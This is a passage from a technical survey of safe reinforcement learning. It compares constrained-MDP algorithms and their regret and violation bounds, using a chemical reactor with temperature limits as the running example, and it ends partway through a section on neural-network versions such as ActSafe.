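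Bura and colleagues attribute DOPE's advantage to its double optimism. However, they ran each algorithm with its original confidence intervals, so the comparison does not separate the effect of optimism about the model from the effect of DOPE's narrower intervals. In the ring, every action has only one possible next state, so DOPE's transition half-widths shrink in proportion to 1/N, while those of OptPess-LP shrink only as 1/√N. With δ = 0.01, the formulas of Liu and colleagues would keep OptPess-LP on the baseline there for more than 200,000 episodes. The narrower intervals may therefore explain much of the difference.

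### DOPE+: a smaller penalty for long episodes

Kihyun Yu and colleagues (2024) tightened both the cost penalty and the reward bonus in their algorithm, DOPE+. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* reports a regret bound that grows as (1/d)√(S²AH⁵K). DOPE's bound has H⁶ under the root, so DOPE+ improves on it by a factor of √H, or 4.9 for a 24-step batch.

The gain comes from what Zuo and colleagues call a total-variance analysis. A simple analysis assumes that the future cost has the largest possible variance at every step. Because that cost is between 0 and 24, its variance is at most 144, so 24 steps could contribute 24 × 144 = 3,456. But if one hour determines whether the batch will be hot, later hours add little variance. The variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of the batch's total cost, which is at most 144. This limit is 24 times smaller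 than the one in the simple analysis, so the error, which grows with the square root of the sum, is 4.9 times smaller.

### When there are too many states for a table

A reactor model can need far more than 20 states. Describing temperature, concentration and jacket temperature with 20 values each gives 8,000 states, and DOPE's linear program for 5 actions and 24 steps would have 7.7 billion unknowns. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* replaces the table with a linear model. It assumes that the reward, cost and transition probabilities are linear functions of p known features of the state and action. It measures uncertainty with an ellipsoid like the one used in linear bandits.

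The resulting algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, does not use the linear program. In each state, it scores every action by adding an optimistic reward, an extra bonus and λ times a pessimistic safety value. The higher an action's score, the more likely the algorithm is to choose it. A larger λ gives safety more weight relative to reward, so the algorithm searches for the smallest λ that passes the safety test.

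Suppose the limit is 12 hot hours. The pessimistic estimate is 15 with λ = 0 and 9 with λ = 300, the largest permitted value. The algorithm tries λ = 150 and gets 11, which passes. It then tries 75, gets 13, which is over the limit, and moves back up to 112.5. After a number of halvings roughly proportional to H, it runs the policy with the smallest λ that has passed. If even λ = 300 had failed, it would have run the baseline.

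With high probability, OPSE-LCMDP satisfies the constraint in every episode. Its regret still grows as √K/d, but the bound has p⁵H⁸ under the square root instead of the S²AH⁵ in the DOPE+ bound, so it does not depend on the number of states. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with K, because OPSE-LCMDP runs the baseline only while its estimate of the baseline's safety is too uncertain.

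The search works because raising λ always improves safety when the value estimates are exact. With several constraints, λ would be a list of numbers and this argument would no longer apply, so the guarantee does not cover a reactor with separate limits on temperature and pressure. The proof also assumes that every episode starts in the same state, which is doubtful if the raw material varies between batches.

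The researchers tested OPSE-LCMDP on a random five-state problem, a small version of the streaming problem, and a random problem with 100 states and 5 features, averaging each result over ten runs. The algorithm never violated the constraint and stopped using the baseline after about 10,000 episodes. DOPE also had no violations in the two smaller problems. The researchers did not run it on the 100-state problem because the matrices for its linear program would have needed at least 10 billion entries.

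These runs needed far fewer episodes than the theory suggests, partly because the researchers picked small multipliers for the uncertainty terms by hand. In the five-state problem, the theorem requires a multiplier on the order of pH, which is 20 before constants and logarithms, and the experiment used 1. The lack of violations is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it with a multiplier that small.

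### When the limit applies at every step

All of these algorithms limit the expected total cost of an episode, but a temperature limit has to hold every hour. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* points out that a limit on every step is formally a special case of a limit on the total. Each unsafe step is given a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0, and the total limit is set to zero.

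However, the algorithms above cannot use this version, because their bonuses divide by the safe baseline's margin. That margin is zero here, since the limit and the baseline's cost are both zero. Raising the limit to 0.01 expected unsafe hours per batch would make the factor 1 + 4H/d in the OptPess-LP bonus 9,601 for a 24-hour batch.

A reactor can be cool now and already bound to overheat, so checking each step separately is not enough either. Suppose operators feed in one ingredient gradually and some of it has not yet reacted. Each percentage point of unreacted ingredient can still heat the contents by 1.5 °C, and full cooling can offset at most 20 °C of the total heating. The temperature limit is 180 °C. The table shows four possible states at the start of the third hour, after which the feed stops.

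| Temperature | Unreacted ingredient | Highest temperature with full cooling | Can the batch finish safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 10% | 150 °C | Yes |
| 165 °C | 10% | 165 °C | Yes |
| 150 °C | 30% | 175 °C | Yes |
| 150 °C | 40% | 190 °C | No |

At 150 °C with 40% unreacted, the temperature is 30 °C below the limit, but no action can keep it from eventually exceeding the limit. The state at 165 °C is safe, even though it is hotter.

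Zuo and colleagues define safety by working backwards from the end of the episode. After the final step, every state counts as safe. Before that, an action is safe if its own cost is within the limit and every state it could lead to is safe at the next step. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

When the reactor is at 145 °C in the second hour, a slow feed always leads to one of the two states with 10% unreacted. A fast feed usually leads to the state with 30% unreacted, but in 2% of batches poor stirring leaves 40%. Both feeds keep the reactor well below 180 °C during the second hour, but only the slow feed is safe, because the rule excludes any action that could lead to a dead end, however unlikely. If some second-hour state allowed only the fast feed, that state would be unsafe too, and so would any first-hour action that could lead to it.

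Zuo and colleagues mention earlier methods by Turchetta and colleagues (2016) and Wachi and Sui (2020). These methods use a learner's ability to return to earlier states when they expand the region it can explore. A batch cannot return to an earlier state once its ingredients have reacted, so the backward definition suits it better because it requires only a safe way to finish.

### Learning which actions have a safe continuation

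The true costs are unknown, so a learner has to apply the backward rule to upper cost bounds. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) do this in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* with an algorithm called LSVI-NEW. Before each episode, the algorithm works backward from the last step to the first. It keeps an action only if, for every possible next state, the upper cost bound is within the limit and the state is in the estimated safe set for the next step. With high probability, every step of every episode is then safe.

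LSVI-NEW needs a list, in advance, of the next states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. In the reactor, engineers would have to know that a fast feed can leave 40% unreacted. If their list omits that state, the controller may allow the fast feed and end up there. If the list wrongly includes an unsafe state for the fast feed, the controller never tries that feed, even if it is the best choice. Shi and colleagues argue that without correct lists, no safe algorithm can keep its average regret shrinking towards zero.

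The algorithm also needs a baseline policy that is known to be safe for a whole episode and whose costs are known. One action can lead to next states with different costs, so the usable margin is smaller than the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit. For example, if the limit is 180 °C, the baseline peaks at 165 °C, and the possible results of one action differ by up to 5 °C, the usable margin is 10 °C instead of 15 °C.

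The trap described for linear bandits is harder to escape when the controller has to look ahead. Even if a faster feed is known to be safe in the second hour, the controller may have to reject it because cooling in the third hour might not be sufficient. A bonus for uncertainty about the second hour would not help. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses for uncertainty about later steps and about the start of the episode, since the first action determines which later states the controller can reach.

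The regret of LSVI-NEW grows as √K divided by the useful margin. The proof also requires that similar actions earn similar rewards and lead to similar later states. A reactor close to a runaway can break this condition, because a slightly faster feed can change the rest of the batch completely.

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) assume in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* that the learner knows a safe action in every state. No state is then a dead end, so the learner can check each step on its own without looking ahead. The reactor at 150 °C with 40% unreacted violates this assumption. The assumption could hold if the plant had an emergency system that could stop the reaction from any condition the controller might reach.

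Even when every state has a safe action, learning to make a sequence of decisions is harder than a bandit problem in one respect. The value of a state is the best score among the actions the learner currently considers safe, so a tiny change in the cost estimates can add or remove a very good action and make the value jump. Roknilamouki and colleagues found that an earlier proof for this setting did not account for these jumps. They repaired the proof for the case where a continuous line of actions connects each action to the safe one.

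The algorithm NCS-LSVI handles other sets of actions, such as those of a car that can either wait at a junction or accelerate through it, with nothing safe in between. The learner first takes random actions very close to the known safe one. With p features and a threshold τ, any action within a distance of τ/√p from the known safe action in feature space is certain to be safe. For example, with four features and a threshold of 0.2, that distance is 0.1. Once these trials have made the estimated safe set stable, the learner applies the optimistic-pessimistic rule. With high probability there are no violations in either phase, and regret again grows as √K.

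Zuo and colleagues require only that some safe policy exists from the starting state, not a list of next states or a known safe action. Their algorithm, SVAE, learns the possible next states by observing them, so it can enter a dead end before detecting that one exists. It allows constraint violations during learning but limits their total.

They also show that a limit at every step can make the reward easier to learn. Banning the fast feed removes the random split between a normal batch and a runaway, so yields vary less from batch to batch. Random transitions contribute at most BD²/4 to the variance, where B is the largest number of random transitions in a safe batch and D is the largest difference in expected future reward between the possible results of one action. With three random transitions and differences of at most 4 percentage points of yield, this variance is at most 12, which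 is a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

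## What does zero violation cost, and what is gained by allowing some?

A controller that must never break a limit needs a known safe policy, and it usually learns more slowly than one allowed some violations. Liu and colleagues compare OptPess-LP with OptCMDP, which is optimistic about constraints as well as reward. OptCMDP's regret bound is proportional to H²√(S³AK), and OptPess-LP's is larger by a factor of H/d, where d is the baseline margin. For a 24-hour batch, that factor is 2.5 with a margin of 9.6 hot hours and 24 with a margin of one hour.

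These are upper bounds, so a loose proof could explain the difference. Lower bounds give firmer evidence, because they show how much reward every algorithm must lose on at least one problem.

### Why a small margin slows learning

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √K, there is a problem on which its regret is at least proportional to √K/ρ. Here ρ is the Slater margin, the largest amount by which a single policy can satisfy every constraint at once.

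The proof uses two plants that the controller cannot reliably tell apart. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, suppose a profitable new recipe has a mean cost exactly at the threshold in plant A and 0.005 above it in plant B. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 10,000 readings has a standard error of 0.005, which is as large as the difference between the plants, so even 10,000 batches will not reliably show which plant the controller is running.

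To keep the expected cost within the limit in plant B, the controller must sometimes run a safe recipe. If the safe recipe has a margin of 0.1, it has to run in 4.8% of batches. The controller must do the same in plant A, where the precaution is unnecessary. If each safe batch earns one unit less, the controller loses 476 units over 10,000 batches. With a margin of 0.05, the share of safe batches rises to 9.1% and the loss to 909 units.

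A controller that may exceed the limit by a total of 50 could run the new recipe every time, since 10,000 × 0.005 = 50. That allowance is half of √K. A fixed allowance would eventually be too small as K grows, so permitting a bounded total violation does not remove the factor 1/ρ.

### Baseline margin and Slater margin

The lower bound contains ρ, but most upper bounds for zero-violation algorithms contain d, which can be much smaller. Suppose the controller rescales reactor temperatures from 20 to 220 °C to costs between 0 and 1, so the limit of 180 °C becomes 0.8. If the baseline peaks at 170 °C, its margin d is 10 °C, or 0.05. If the lowest peak of any recipe is 80 °C, the largest margin ρ is 100 °C, or 0.5.

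Poor records can also make d small, because Zuo and Stradi measure it from the known upper limit on the baseline's cost. A baseline that peaks at 140 °C still has d = 0.05 if the operators can only show that it stays below 170 °C.

### S-OPS: mixing a new policy with the baseline

Stradi and colleagues introduced Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), an algorithm that starts from a known baseline. The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, for example because product prices change, while the costs and the reactor's behaviour follow fixed distributions. Regret here compares the learner with the best single safe policy in hindsight.

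Before each episode, S-OPS takes three steps:

1. It forms the set of policies that could satisfy the limit according to the lower cost bounds, and picks one from this set by favouring actions that did well in earlier episodes.
2. It computes an upper bound w on the expected cost of that policy.
3. If w is within the threshold τ, it runs the policy. Otherwise, it runs the baseline with probability λ = (w − τ)/(w − b) and the new policy with probability 1 − λ, where b is the known upper limit on the baseline's cost.

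With several constraints, it uses the largest λ that any of them requires. The expected cost of the random choice is then at most λb + (1 − λ)w. When there is one constraint, this bound equals τ.

The baseline's margin determines how often the new policy can run. If the new policy's upper bound on peak temperature is 30 °C above the limit, the baseline has to run in 75% of batches when its margin is 10 °C, but in only 23% when its margin is 100 °C.

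S-OPS explores from the first episode, when OptPess-LP would still be running only the baseline. At that point, its only information is that no peak can exceed 220 °C. With a baseline peak of 170 °C and a limit of 180 °C, it runs the baseline with probability λ = (220 − 180)/(220 − 170) = 0.8. On average, one batch in five therefore runs an untested policy that picks jacket settings at random. The zero-violation guarantee covers only the average over the random choice between the two policies.

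The original analysis of S-OPS gave a regret bound proportional to √K/d² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi reduced it to √K/d without changing how the algorithm chooses policies. With one constraint, the mixing rule implies

λd = (1 − λ)(w − τ).

The left side determines how much reward the controller loses by running the baseline. The right side is the new policy's possible excess cost, multiplied by the probability that the policy runs. Each run provides data that help narrow w, so the sum of the right side over all episodes grows only as √K. Dividing by d gives √K/d. The earlier proof left out the factor 1 − λ and handled separately the case where the new policy runs very rarely, which introduced a second factor of 1/d.

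### MA-OPS: finding a safer baseline first

If a small margin slows learning, it can pay to look for a better baseline before trying to increase the reward. Zuo and Stradi's Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search (MA-OPS) does this. During the search, it ignores reward and repeats the following steps:

1. Using lower cost bounds, it finds the policy that could have the largest margin. That margin is an upper estimate of ρ.
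2. If the original baseline's margin is at least half of this estimate, it keeps the original baseline and ends the search.
3. Using upper cost bounds, it computes a margin that the new policy is certain to have. If this is at least half of the upper estimate, the new policy becomes the baseline and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, it mixes the new policy with the original baseline by the S-OPS rule. Once the new policy has run, it updates the bounds and starts again.

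Suppose the original margin is 10 °C and the data allow some recipe to have a margin of up to 120 °C. The upper bound on that recipe's peak is 130 °C, so its certain margin is 50 °C. This is less than half of 120 °C, so the search continues. After more batches, the upper estimate of the margin falls to 110 °C and the certain margin rises to 60 °C, which is more than half of that estimate. The search then ends with a baseline whose margin is at least half of ρ, and MA-OPS continues with S-OPS from that baseline.

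The regret bound, without constants and logarithms, is

√K/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The first term comes from learning with the better baseline and the second from searching for it. With K = 10,000, d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the first term is 100/0.5 = 200 and the second is 1/0.025 = 40, for a total of 240. S-OPS with the original baseline has a bound of 100/0.05 = 2,000. The table shows how the result depends on ρ.

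| Slater margin ρ | √K/ρ | 1/(dρ) | MA-OPS total | S-OPS, √K/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 80 | 480 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 240 | 2,000 |

Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that satisfies the constraints in every episode can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The √K/ρ term comes from a pair of plants like A and B above. The other term comes from a controller that has two profitable recipes, one with a margin of ρ and one that breaks the limit, and does not know which is which.

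Telling the recipes apart takes about 1/ρ² runs. Until it has done so, a safe controller can use them in only a fraction d/ρ of episodes, so collecting enough runs takes about 1/(dρ) episodes. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the controller needs about 100 runs and can make one in every ten episodes, so it needs about 1,000 episodes in total. The proof requires ρ to be at most 1/8, so it covers the table's rows for ρ = 0.05 and 0.1 but not the example with ρ = 0.5, where only the upper bound of 240 applies.

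The table's numbers compare growth rates and cannot be used to predict how many batches a plant will need. The full bound on the search length includes a factor of H²X²A, where X counts every state at every step. For the earlier reactor with 20 states, 24 steps and 5 actions, X is 480 and the factor is 664 million. With d = 9.6 and ρ = 12 hot hours, the bound is 5.8 million batches. Engineers who already know a colder recipe with a much larger margin can skip the search by giving the controller that recipe as the baseline, even if nobody would choose it for production.

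### The case for allowing some violation

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) introduces OptCMDP, which needs no safe baseline policy. The algorithm considers every model consistent with the data and runs the policy that looks best in the most favourable one. With high probability, this set includes the true model, so the planning problem has a solution whenever a safe policy exists. The bounds on regret and total constraint violation both grow as √K, where K is the number of episodes, and neither depends on a safety margin.

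Stradi and colleagues extend this to changing rewards with SV-OPS, which runs the optimistic policy of S-OPS without mixing in a baseline. Its regret and violation also grow as √K. S-OPS can therefore be seen as SV-OPS with an added safety rule, which introduces the extra factor 1/d in the regret of S-OPS.

*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives two reasons for accepting small violations. First, harm often increases gradually around a limit, and equipment often has safety factors built in. In a drug trial, a drop in a liver-function score slightly beyond the protocol's limit affects the patient in almost the same way as a drop just within it. Second, a limit on a mean does not guarantee that every trial stays within the limit, so a small excess in the mean may change the overall risk very little.

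The DOSLB algorithm allows every action whose lower cost bound is within the threshold and runs the one with the highest upper reward bound. In a linear problem with a single best action, that action lies at a corner where several constraints meet. DOSLB soon learns which constraints form the corner, though not exactly where the corner is. From then on, it errs by running actions slightly beyond the limit, which earn at least as much as the best safe action.

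As a result, its regret grows only as (log K)², while its total violation grows as √K. This regret counts only losses, so extra reward from unsafe trials does not reduce it. Ignoring constants, (ln K)² is 85 for 10,000 trials, slightly below √K = 100. For a million trials, the values are 191 and 1,000, so the advantage appears mainly in long runs. If the plant tolerates a fixed excess, such as 1 °C, the violation beyond that tolerance also grows only as (log K)².

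Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than √K on every problem. They use the example of a controller that must choose the largest x for which ax ≤ 0.25, where a is unknown. If a is either 0.495 or 0.505, the best x is about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. With a noise standard deviation of 1, 10,000 trials near x = 0.5 estimate a to within about 0.02, which is too coarse to distinguish the two cases. Always choosing x = 0.5 gives a total regret of about 50 in the first case and a total violation of 25 in the second. Choosing a smaller x reduces violation but increases regret.

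For a reactor, this argument is weakest in the early trials. In the running example, a doubly optimistic controller would start with the 140 °C set-point and overheat the reactor. A limit on the mean peak temperature can also let many individual batches exceed that limit. If single peaks have a standard deviation of 3 °C, a mean of exactly 180 °C puts half of all batches over 180 °C, and a mean of 181 °C puts 63% over. A real safety limit therefore needs a lower threshold for the mean, whether or not the controller tolerates violations.

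### How safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones

The meaning of a violation bound depends on whether the sum includes negative terms. Suppose a reactor has a limit of 180 °C and peaks at 200 °C in each of its first 10 batches and at 179 °C in each of the next 200. The table shows the total violation under both definitions.

| Batches completed | Signed sum | Sum of positive excesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 °C | 200 °C |
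| 110 | 100 °C | 200 °C |
| 210 | 0 °C | 200 °C |

After 210 batches, the signed sum is the same as for a reactor that never went over the limit. Stradi and colleagues call such cancellation unreasonable for driving, where avoiding one collision does not undo an earlier crash. Chen and colleagues object that it lets a learner offset later violations by staying below the limit first. They accept this for resource use but not for safety.

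Signed bounds are common for dual methods, which replace the constraint with a penalty on each unit of cost. They raise the penalty after a violation and lower it after a safe episode. These methods need less computation than OptCMDP, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum for them and left open whether the sum of positive excesses could be bounded too. Zuo and Stradi report that later work has answered this question. Müller and colleagues (2024) proved that this sum can grow more slowly than K, and Stradi and colleagues proved a bound of order √K in a separate 2025 paper.

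### Learning without a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues offer a dual method, OptPess-PrimalDual, for plants without a known safe policy. It requires the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. The algorithm is optimistic about both reward and cost. Its only pessimism is an amount εₖ that it adds to the estimated total cost in episode k, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

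εₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so its sum grows as √K. That is enough to cancel the errors from optimism, and the signed violation stays below a constant however long the run is. The cancellation is deliberate: later episodes aim below the limit to make up for earlier ones above it.

The constant can be very large. In early episodes εₖ exceeds the margin d, so there may be no policy that meets the tightened limit. The number of such episodes is on the order of H⁴S³A/d². For the reactor with 20 states, 5 actions, 24 steps and a margin of 9.6 hot hours, this is 144 million batches, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, so the theorem offers no useful protection in a run of 10,000 batches.

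CV-OPS, from Stradi and colleagues, assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists, and it bounds the sum of positive excesses. In its first phase, one learner picks policies to reduce cost while another shifts weight to the constraint that is worst satisfied. The phase ends once the measured costs are too far below the limits for noise to explain the gap. CV-OPS then runs S-OPS, using as its baseline a random choice among the policies already played, which has a margin of at least ρ/2. With high probability, all violations of the expected limit therefore occur in the first phase.

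The violation bound depends on K only through logarithms, but it grows as 1/ρ⁴. Without the other factors, 1/ρ⁴ is 16 for ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 for ρ = 0.1. SV-OPS has a bound of √K, which is 100 after 10,000 episodes. With ρ = 0.1, the first bound becomes smaller than √K only after 100 million episodes. A bounded total violation is therefore not automatically safer than a growing one over the life of a plant.

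*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar two-phase approach to controllers with several goals, such as yield and energy use. If a strictly safe policy is known in advance, then with high probability every policy the method runs satisfies the limits in expectation. Otherwise, the method first learns a safe policy, and its total violation is at most a constant.

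For limits at every step, SVAE also starts without a safe policy. It keeps an action as a candidate while the lower bound on its cost is within the limit and every next state seen so far still has a candidate action. Zuo and colleagues prove that its total step-wise violation is at most on the order of

H√(SAK) + S²AH².

If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least Δ, the first term becomes SAH/Δ. Ruling out an action that exceeds the limit by Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials, and each trial adds Δ to the violation, so the action contributes about 1/Δ in total. For the example reactor, the second term is 1.15 million. Each step can add at most 1 to the violation, so a 24-step batch can add at most 24, and the bound is uninformative until the reactor has run more than 48,000 batches.

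Rare dead ends are the hardest to learn. In the earlier example, the fast feed leaves 40% of the ingredient unreacted in 2% of batches. If all five actions in that state exceed the limit by 10 °C, or 0.05 on the rescaled range, ruling out each takes about 400 trials, or 2,000 in all. The reactor reaches the state only once in 50 fast feeds, so ruling out the fast feed takes about 100,000 batches, of which 2,000 overheat. Zuo and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple problems, the number of trials any reliable method needs to rule out an unsafe action grows in the same way.

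Engineers who already know about the dead end can exclude the fast feed before learning starts.

### When the limit itself is uncertain

The controller may also have to estimate the threshold. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study this case with an algorithm called SPOT, which receives a noisy measurement of the threshold at each step. SPOT averages recent measurements and adds or subtracts a confidence half-width to get either a pessimistic threshold, which is the strictest limit the data allow, or an optimistic one, which is the loosest.

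Suppose tests suggest that a reactor lining can withstand 180 °C, give or take 4 °C. The pessimistic threshold is then 176 °C and the optimistic one is 184 °C. SPOT can also use a weighted average of the two, although the theorems cover only the two extremes. For example, a weight of 0.25 on the optimistic threshold gives a limit of 178 °C.

Regret and violation grow as √K whether SPOT is optimistic or pessimistic about the threshold. Pessimism adds a factor of about √(SA) to part of the regret bound, while the violation bounds for a single constraint have nearly the same form. Zuo and He describe a trade-off between safety and reward, but their upper bounds show the loss in reward more clearly than the gain in safety. The pessimistic version does not guarantee zero violation, because SPOT remains optimistic about how well each policy satisfies the constraint. It also measures violation as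 a signed sum. Controlling a plant with a critical but uncertain limit would require pessimism about both the threshold and the process.

### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out logarithms and every factor except K and the margins, assuming the margins are at most 1. LC-LUCB and DOSLB are for linear bandits, and the other algorithms are for sequences of decisions. "Slack" means that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare.

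| Algorithm | What it assumes | Regret | Violation | How it counts violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB | Known safe action | √K/d | 0 | Mean cost of each action |
| OptPess-LP | Known safe policy and its cost | √K/d + 1/d² | 0 | Expected cost of each episode |
| DOPE+ | Known safe policy and its cost | √K/d + 1/d² | 0 | Expected cost of each episode |
| LSVI-NEW | Known safe policy, its costs and all possible next states | √K divided by the usable margin | 0 | Mean cost at each step |
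| S-OPS | Known safe policy and a limit on its cost | √K/d | 0 | Expected cost, averaged over the random choice of policy |
| MA-OPS | Known safe policy and a limit on its cost | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 0 | Expected cost, averaged over the random choice of policy |
| CV-OPS | Slack | √K/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ | Positive excesses per episode |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Slack, and the cost of one strictly safe policy | √K/d + 1/d² | Bounded | Signed sum over episodes |
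| OptCMDP | Some safe policy exists | √K | √K | Positive excesses per episode |
| SVAE | Some safe policy exists | √K | √K, or logarithmic with a cost gap | Positive excesses per step |
| DOSLB | A linear problem with one best action | (log K)² | √K | Positive excesses per trial |
| SPOT | Slack, and noisy readings of the threshold | √K | √K | Signed sum over episodes |

For OptPess-PrimalDual, d is the margin of the strictly safe policy whose cost the learner knows.

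### Which plant limits suit which guarantee?

A vessel's pressure limit, or the temperature at which a reaction runs away, must never be exceeded at any step, because one excess can destroy the equipment and no later batch makes up for it. Among the algorithms in the table, LSVI-NEW comes closest to meeting this requirement for a sequence of decisions and LC-LUCB for a single set-point, although both limit only a mean. S-OPS and MA-OPS are unsuitable, despite the zeros in the table, because they sometimes run policies that may be unsafe. Li and colleagues mention operating temperatures as a use for their safe multi-objective method, but its step-wise limit applies to an average over many batches.

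Some limits protect against slow damage, such as catalyst ageing or deposits on a cooling surface. Running a few degrees too hot shortens the catalyst's life slightly, and running a later batch cooler does not restore it. The sum of positive excesses measures this kind of harm, so OptCMDP, SVAE or DOSLB can be reasonable if the plant can withstand the largest early excess. Engineers can limit that excess by restricting the available actions beforehand. DOSLB, by Chen and colleagues, allows for this by accepting known hard limits on the actions alongside the unknown constraints it learns.

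A signed sum is appropriate when the plant actually combines its batches. If several batches go into one storage tank and the specification applies to the mixture, a batch with little by-product offsets one with too much. The tank must be able to hold all the batches in the sum at once, because a cleaner batch next week cannot offset one that has already shipped. A monthly energy budget also allows low use to offset high use within the month.

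Many plants have both critical and tolerant limits, and treating them all as critical can slow learning unnecessarily. The smallest margin, d, determines the reward bonus in LC-LUCB and the regret bound of S-OPS. Suppose the temperature margin is 0.1 and the margin on the monthly energy budget is 0.01. If the controller applies the pessimistic test only to temperature, d rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and the term √K/d becomes ten times smaller. The theorems above assume the same treatment for all constraints, so treating the two limits differently would require a separate proof for the energy budget.

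## Can the method be used with neural network models and offline-trained controllers?

Tables, linear features and Gaussian processes become impractical when a plant has dozens of continuous measurements and years of logged readings. For example, fitting a Gaussian process to 100,000 readings requires inverting a matrix with 10 billion entries. Neural networks can handle this much data, and since 2020 researchers have adapted optimistic and pessimistic planning to them. But the safety theorems require a proven error bound, which a trained network doesn't come with.

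### Ensembles as uncertainty estimates

The networks learn a dynamics model f, which predicts the next state from the current state and action:

sₕ₊₁ = f(sₕ, aₕ) + noise.

To estimate how wrong the prediction could be, researchers train an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The ensemble's average prediction is μ, and the standard deviation σ of the predictions measures how much the networks disagree. They usually agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. As with a Gaussian process, the confidence set contains every model that stays within βσ of μ.

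Suppose five networks predict that 10, 10, 12, 14 and 14% of an ingredient will remain unreacted after the next hour. The average is 12% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. With β = 2, the band runs from 8% to 16%.

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble should reflect missing data, not noisy measurements, because exploring can remedy only missing data. Each network in a probabilistic ensemble also predicts the size of the noise, which separates these two sources of uncertainty.

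The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. If no past batch came close to a runaway, all five may extend the same gentle temperature trend into the range where the reaction accelerates. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, warn that neural networks are not calibrated in general, so the true outcome may fall outside their bands more often than intended. Engineers can widen the bands after comparing predictions with real outcomes, but only for conditions under which the plant has already run.

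### Planning inside the uncertainty band

An optimistic planner needs the best combination of policy and plausible model, and searching for both at once is generally intractable. Curi and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called H-UCRL, which treats the choice of model as an extra control input. It writes every plausible model as

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + βσ(s, a)ξ(s, a), with ξ between −1 and 1.

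At each step, the planner chooses both the action and ξ, as if it could steer the process to any point in the band. Standard planning methods can then solve the problem. The H in the name stands for "hallucinated" because this extra control exists only in the model.

A safe controller uses the optimistic end of the band for reward and the pessimistic end for cost. In the example, less unreacted ingredient means more product, so the reward calculation uses 8%. The cost calculation uses 16%, because unreacted ingredient can still release heat. If each percentage point can heat the contents by 1.5 °C, a reactor at 160 °C without further cooling would peak at 172 °C with 8% unreacted and at 184 °C with 16%. The average prediction gives 178 °C, so a planner that ignored the disagreement would accept a plan that might break the 180 °C limit.

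H-UCRL has no safety constraint, but its tests show why optimism matters. When the task was to swing up a pendulum with a penalty for using force, planners that relied on average predictions left the pendulum hanging, while H-UCRL swung it up reliably with either Gaussian processes or neural ensembles as its model.

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a simpler approximation that draws random candidates for the next state from the band and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sampling is less suitable for cost because a small sample can miss the dangerous cases. If the planner draws ten next states from a normal distribution, the highest exceeds μ + 2σ only about one time in five.

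### ActSafe: expand first, then exploit

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, combine optimistic exploration with a pessimistic limit on the expected total cost of an episode. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. **Expansion.** For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task reward. It runs the safe policy that could pass through the states and actions with the most model uncertainty, judged by the most favourable plausible model.
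2. **Exploitation.** It then maximises the task reward over the enlarged set of safe policies.

The safe set grows much as it does in SafeOpt, with whole policies in place of settings. Let P(π′) be the highest expected cost of a known safe policy π′ under any plausible model, and let D(π, π′) limit how much the expected cost can change on switching to π. ActSafe admits π if

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ τ.

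For example, if the limit is 12 hot hours and P(π′) is 9, it admits every policy for which D is at most 3.

A theorem by As and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode respects the limit on expected cost. After enough episodes, the final policy is also within ε of the best reachable one. The theorem requires at least one known safe policy, normally distributed noise, limits on how sharply the dynamics and cost can change, and a known bound B on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. It also assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, so only the dynamics must be learned.

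The theorem's bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length H. Controlling a reactor every half hour instead of every hour would double H and multiply the bound by at least 64. Like SafeOpt's bound, this one is too loose for planning a trial.

The first experiments used Gaussian process models of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of learning, whereas a version that planned with only the average prediction did, but ActSafe ended with a lower reward than that version. Ten episodes are too few to establish a low violation rate, since even 50 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a rate of nearly 6%.

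### What the neural version of ActSafe leaves out

The practical version learns from camera images and uses a policy with 750,000 parameters, far more than SafeOpt can handle. It differs from the theory in four ways.

- An ensemble of networks replaces the Gaussian process, so there is no proven value of β.
- The planner no longer searches for the worst plausible model. It adds λσ to the cost of each step, and the researchers tune λ by hand.
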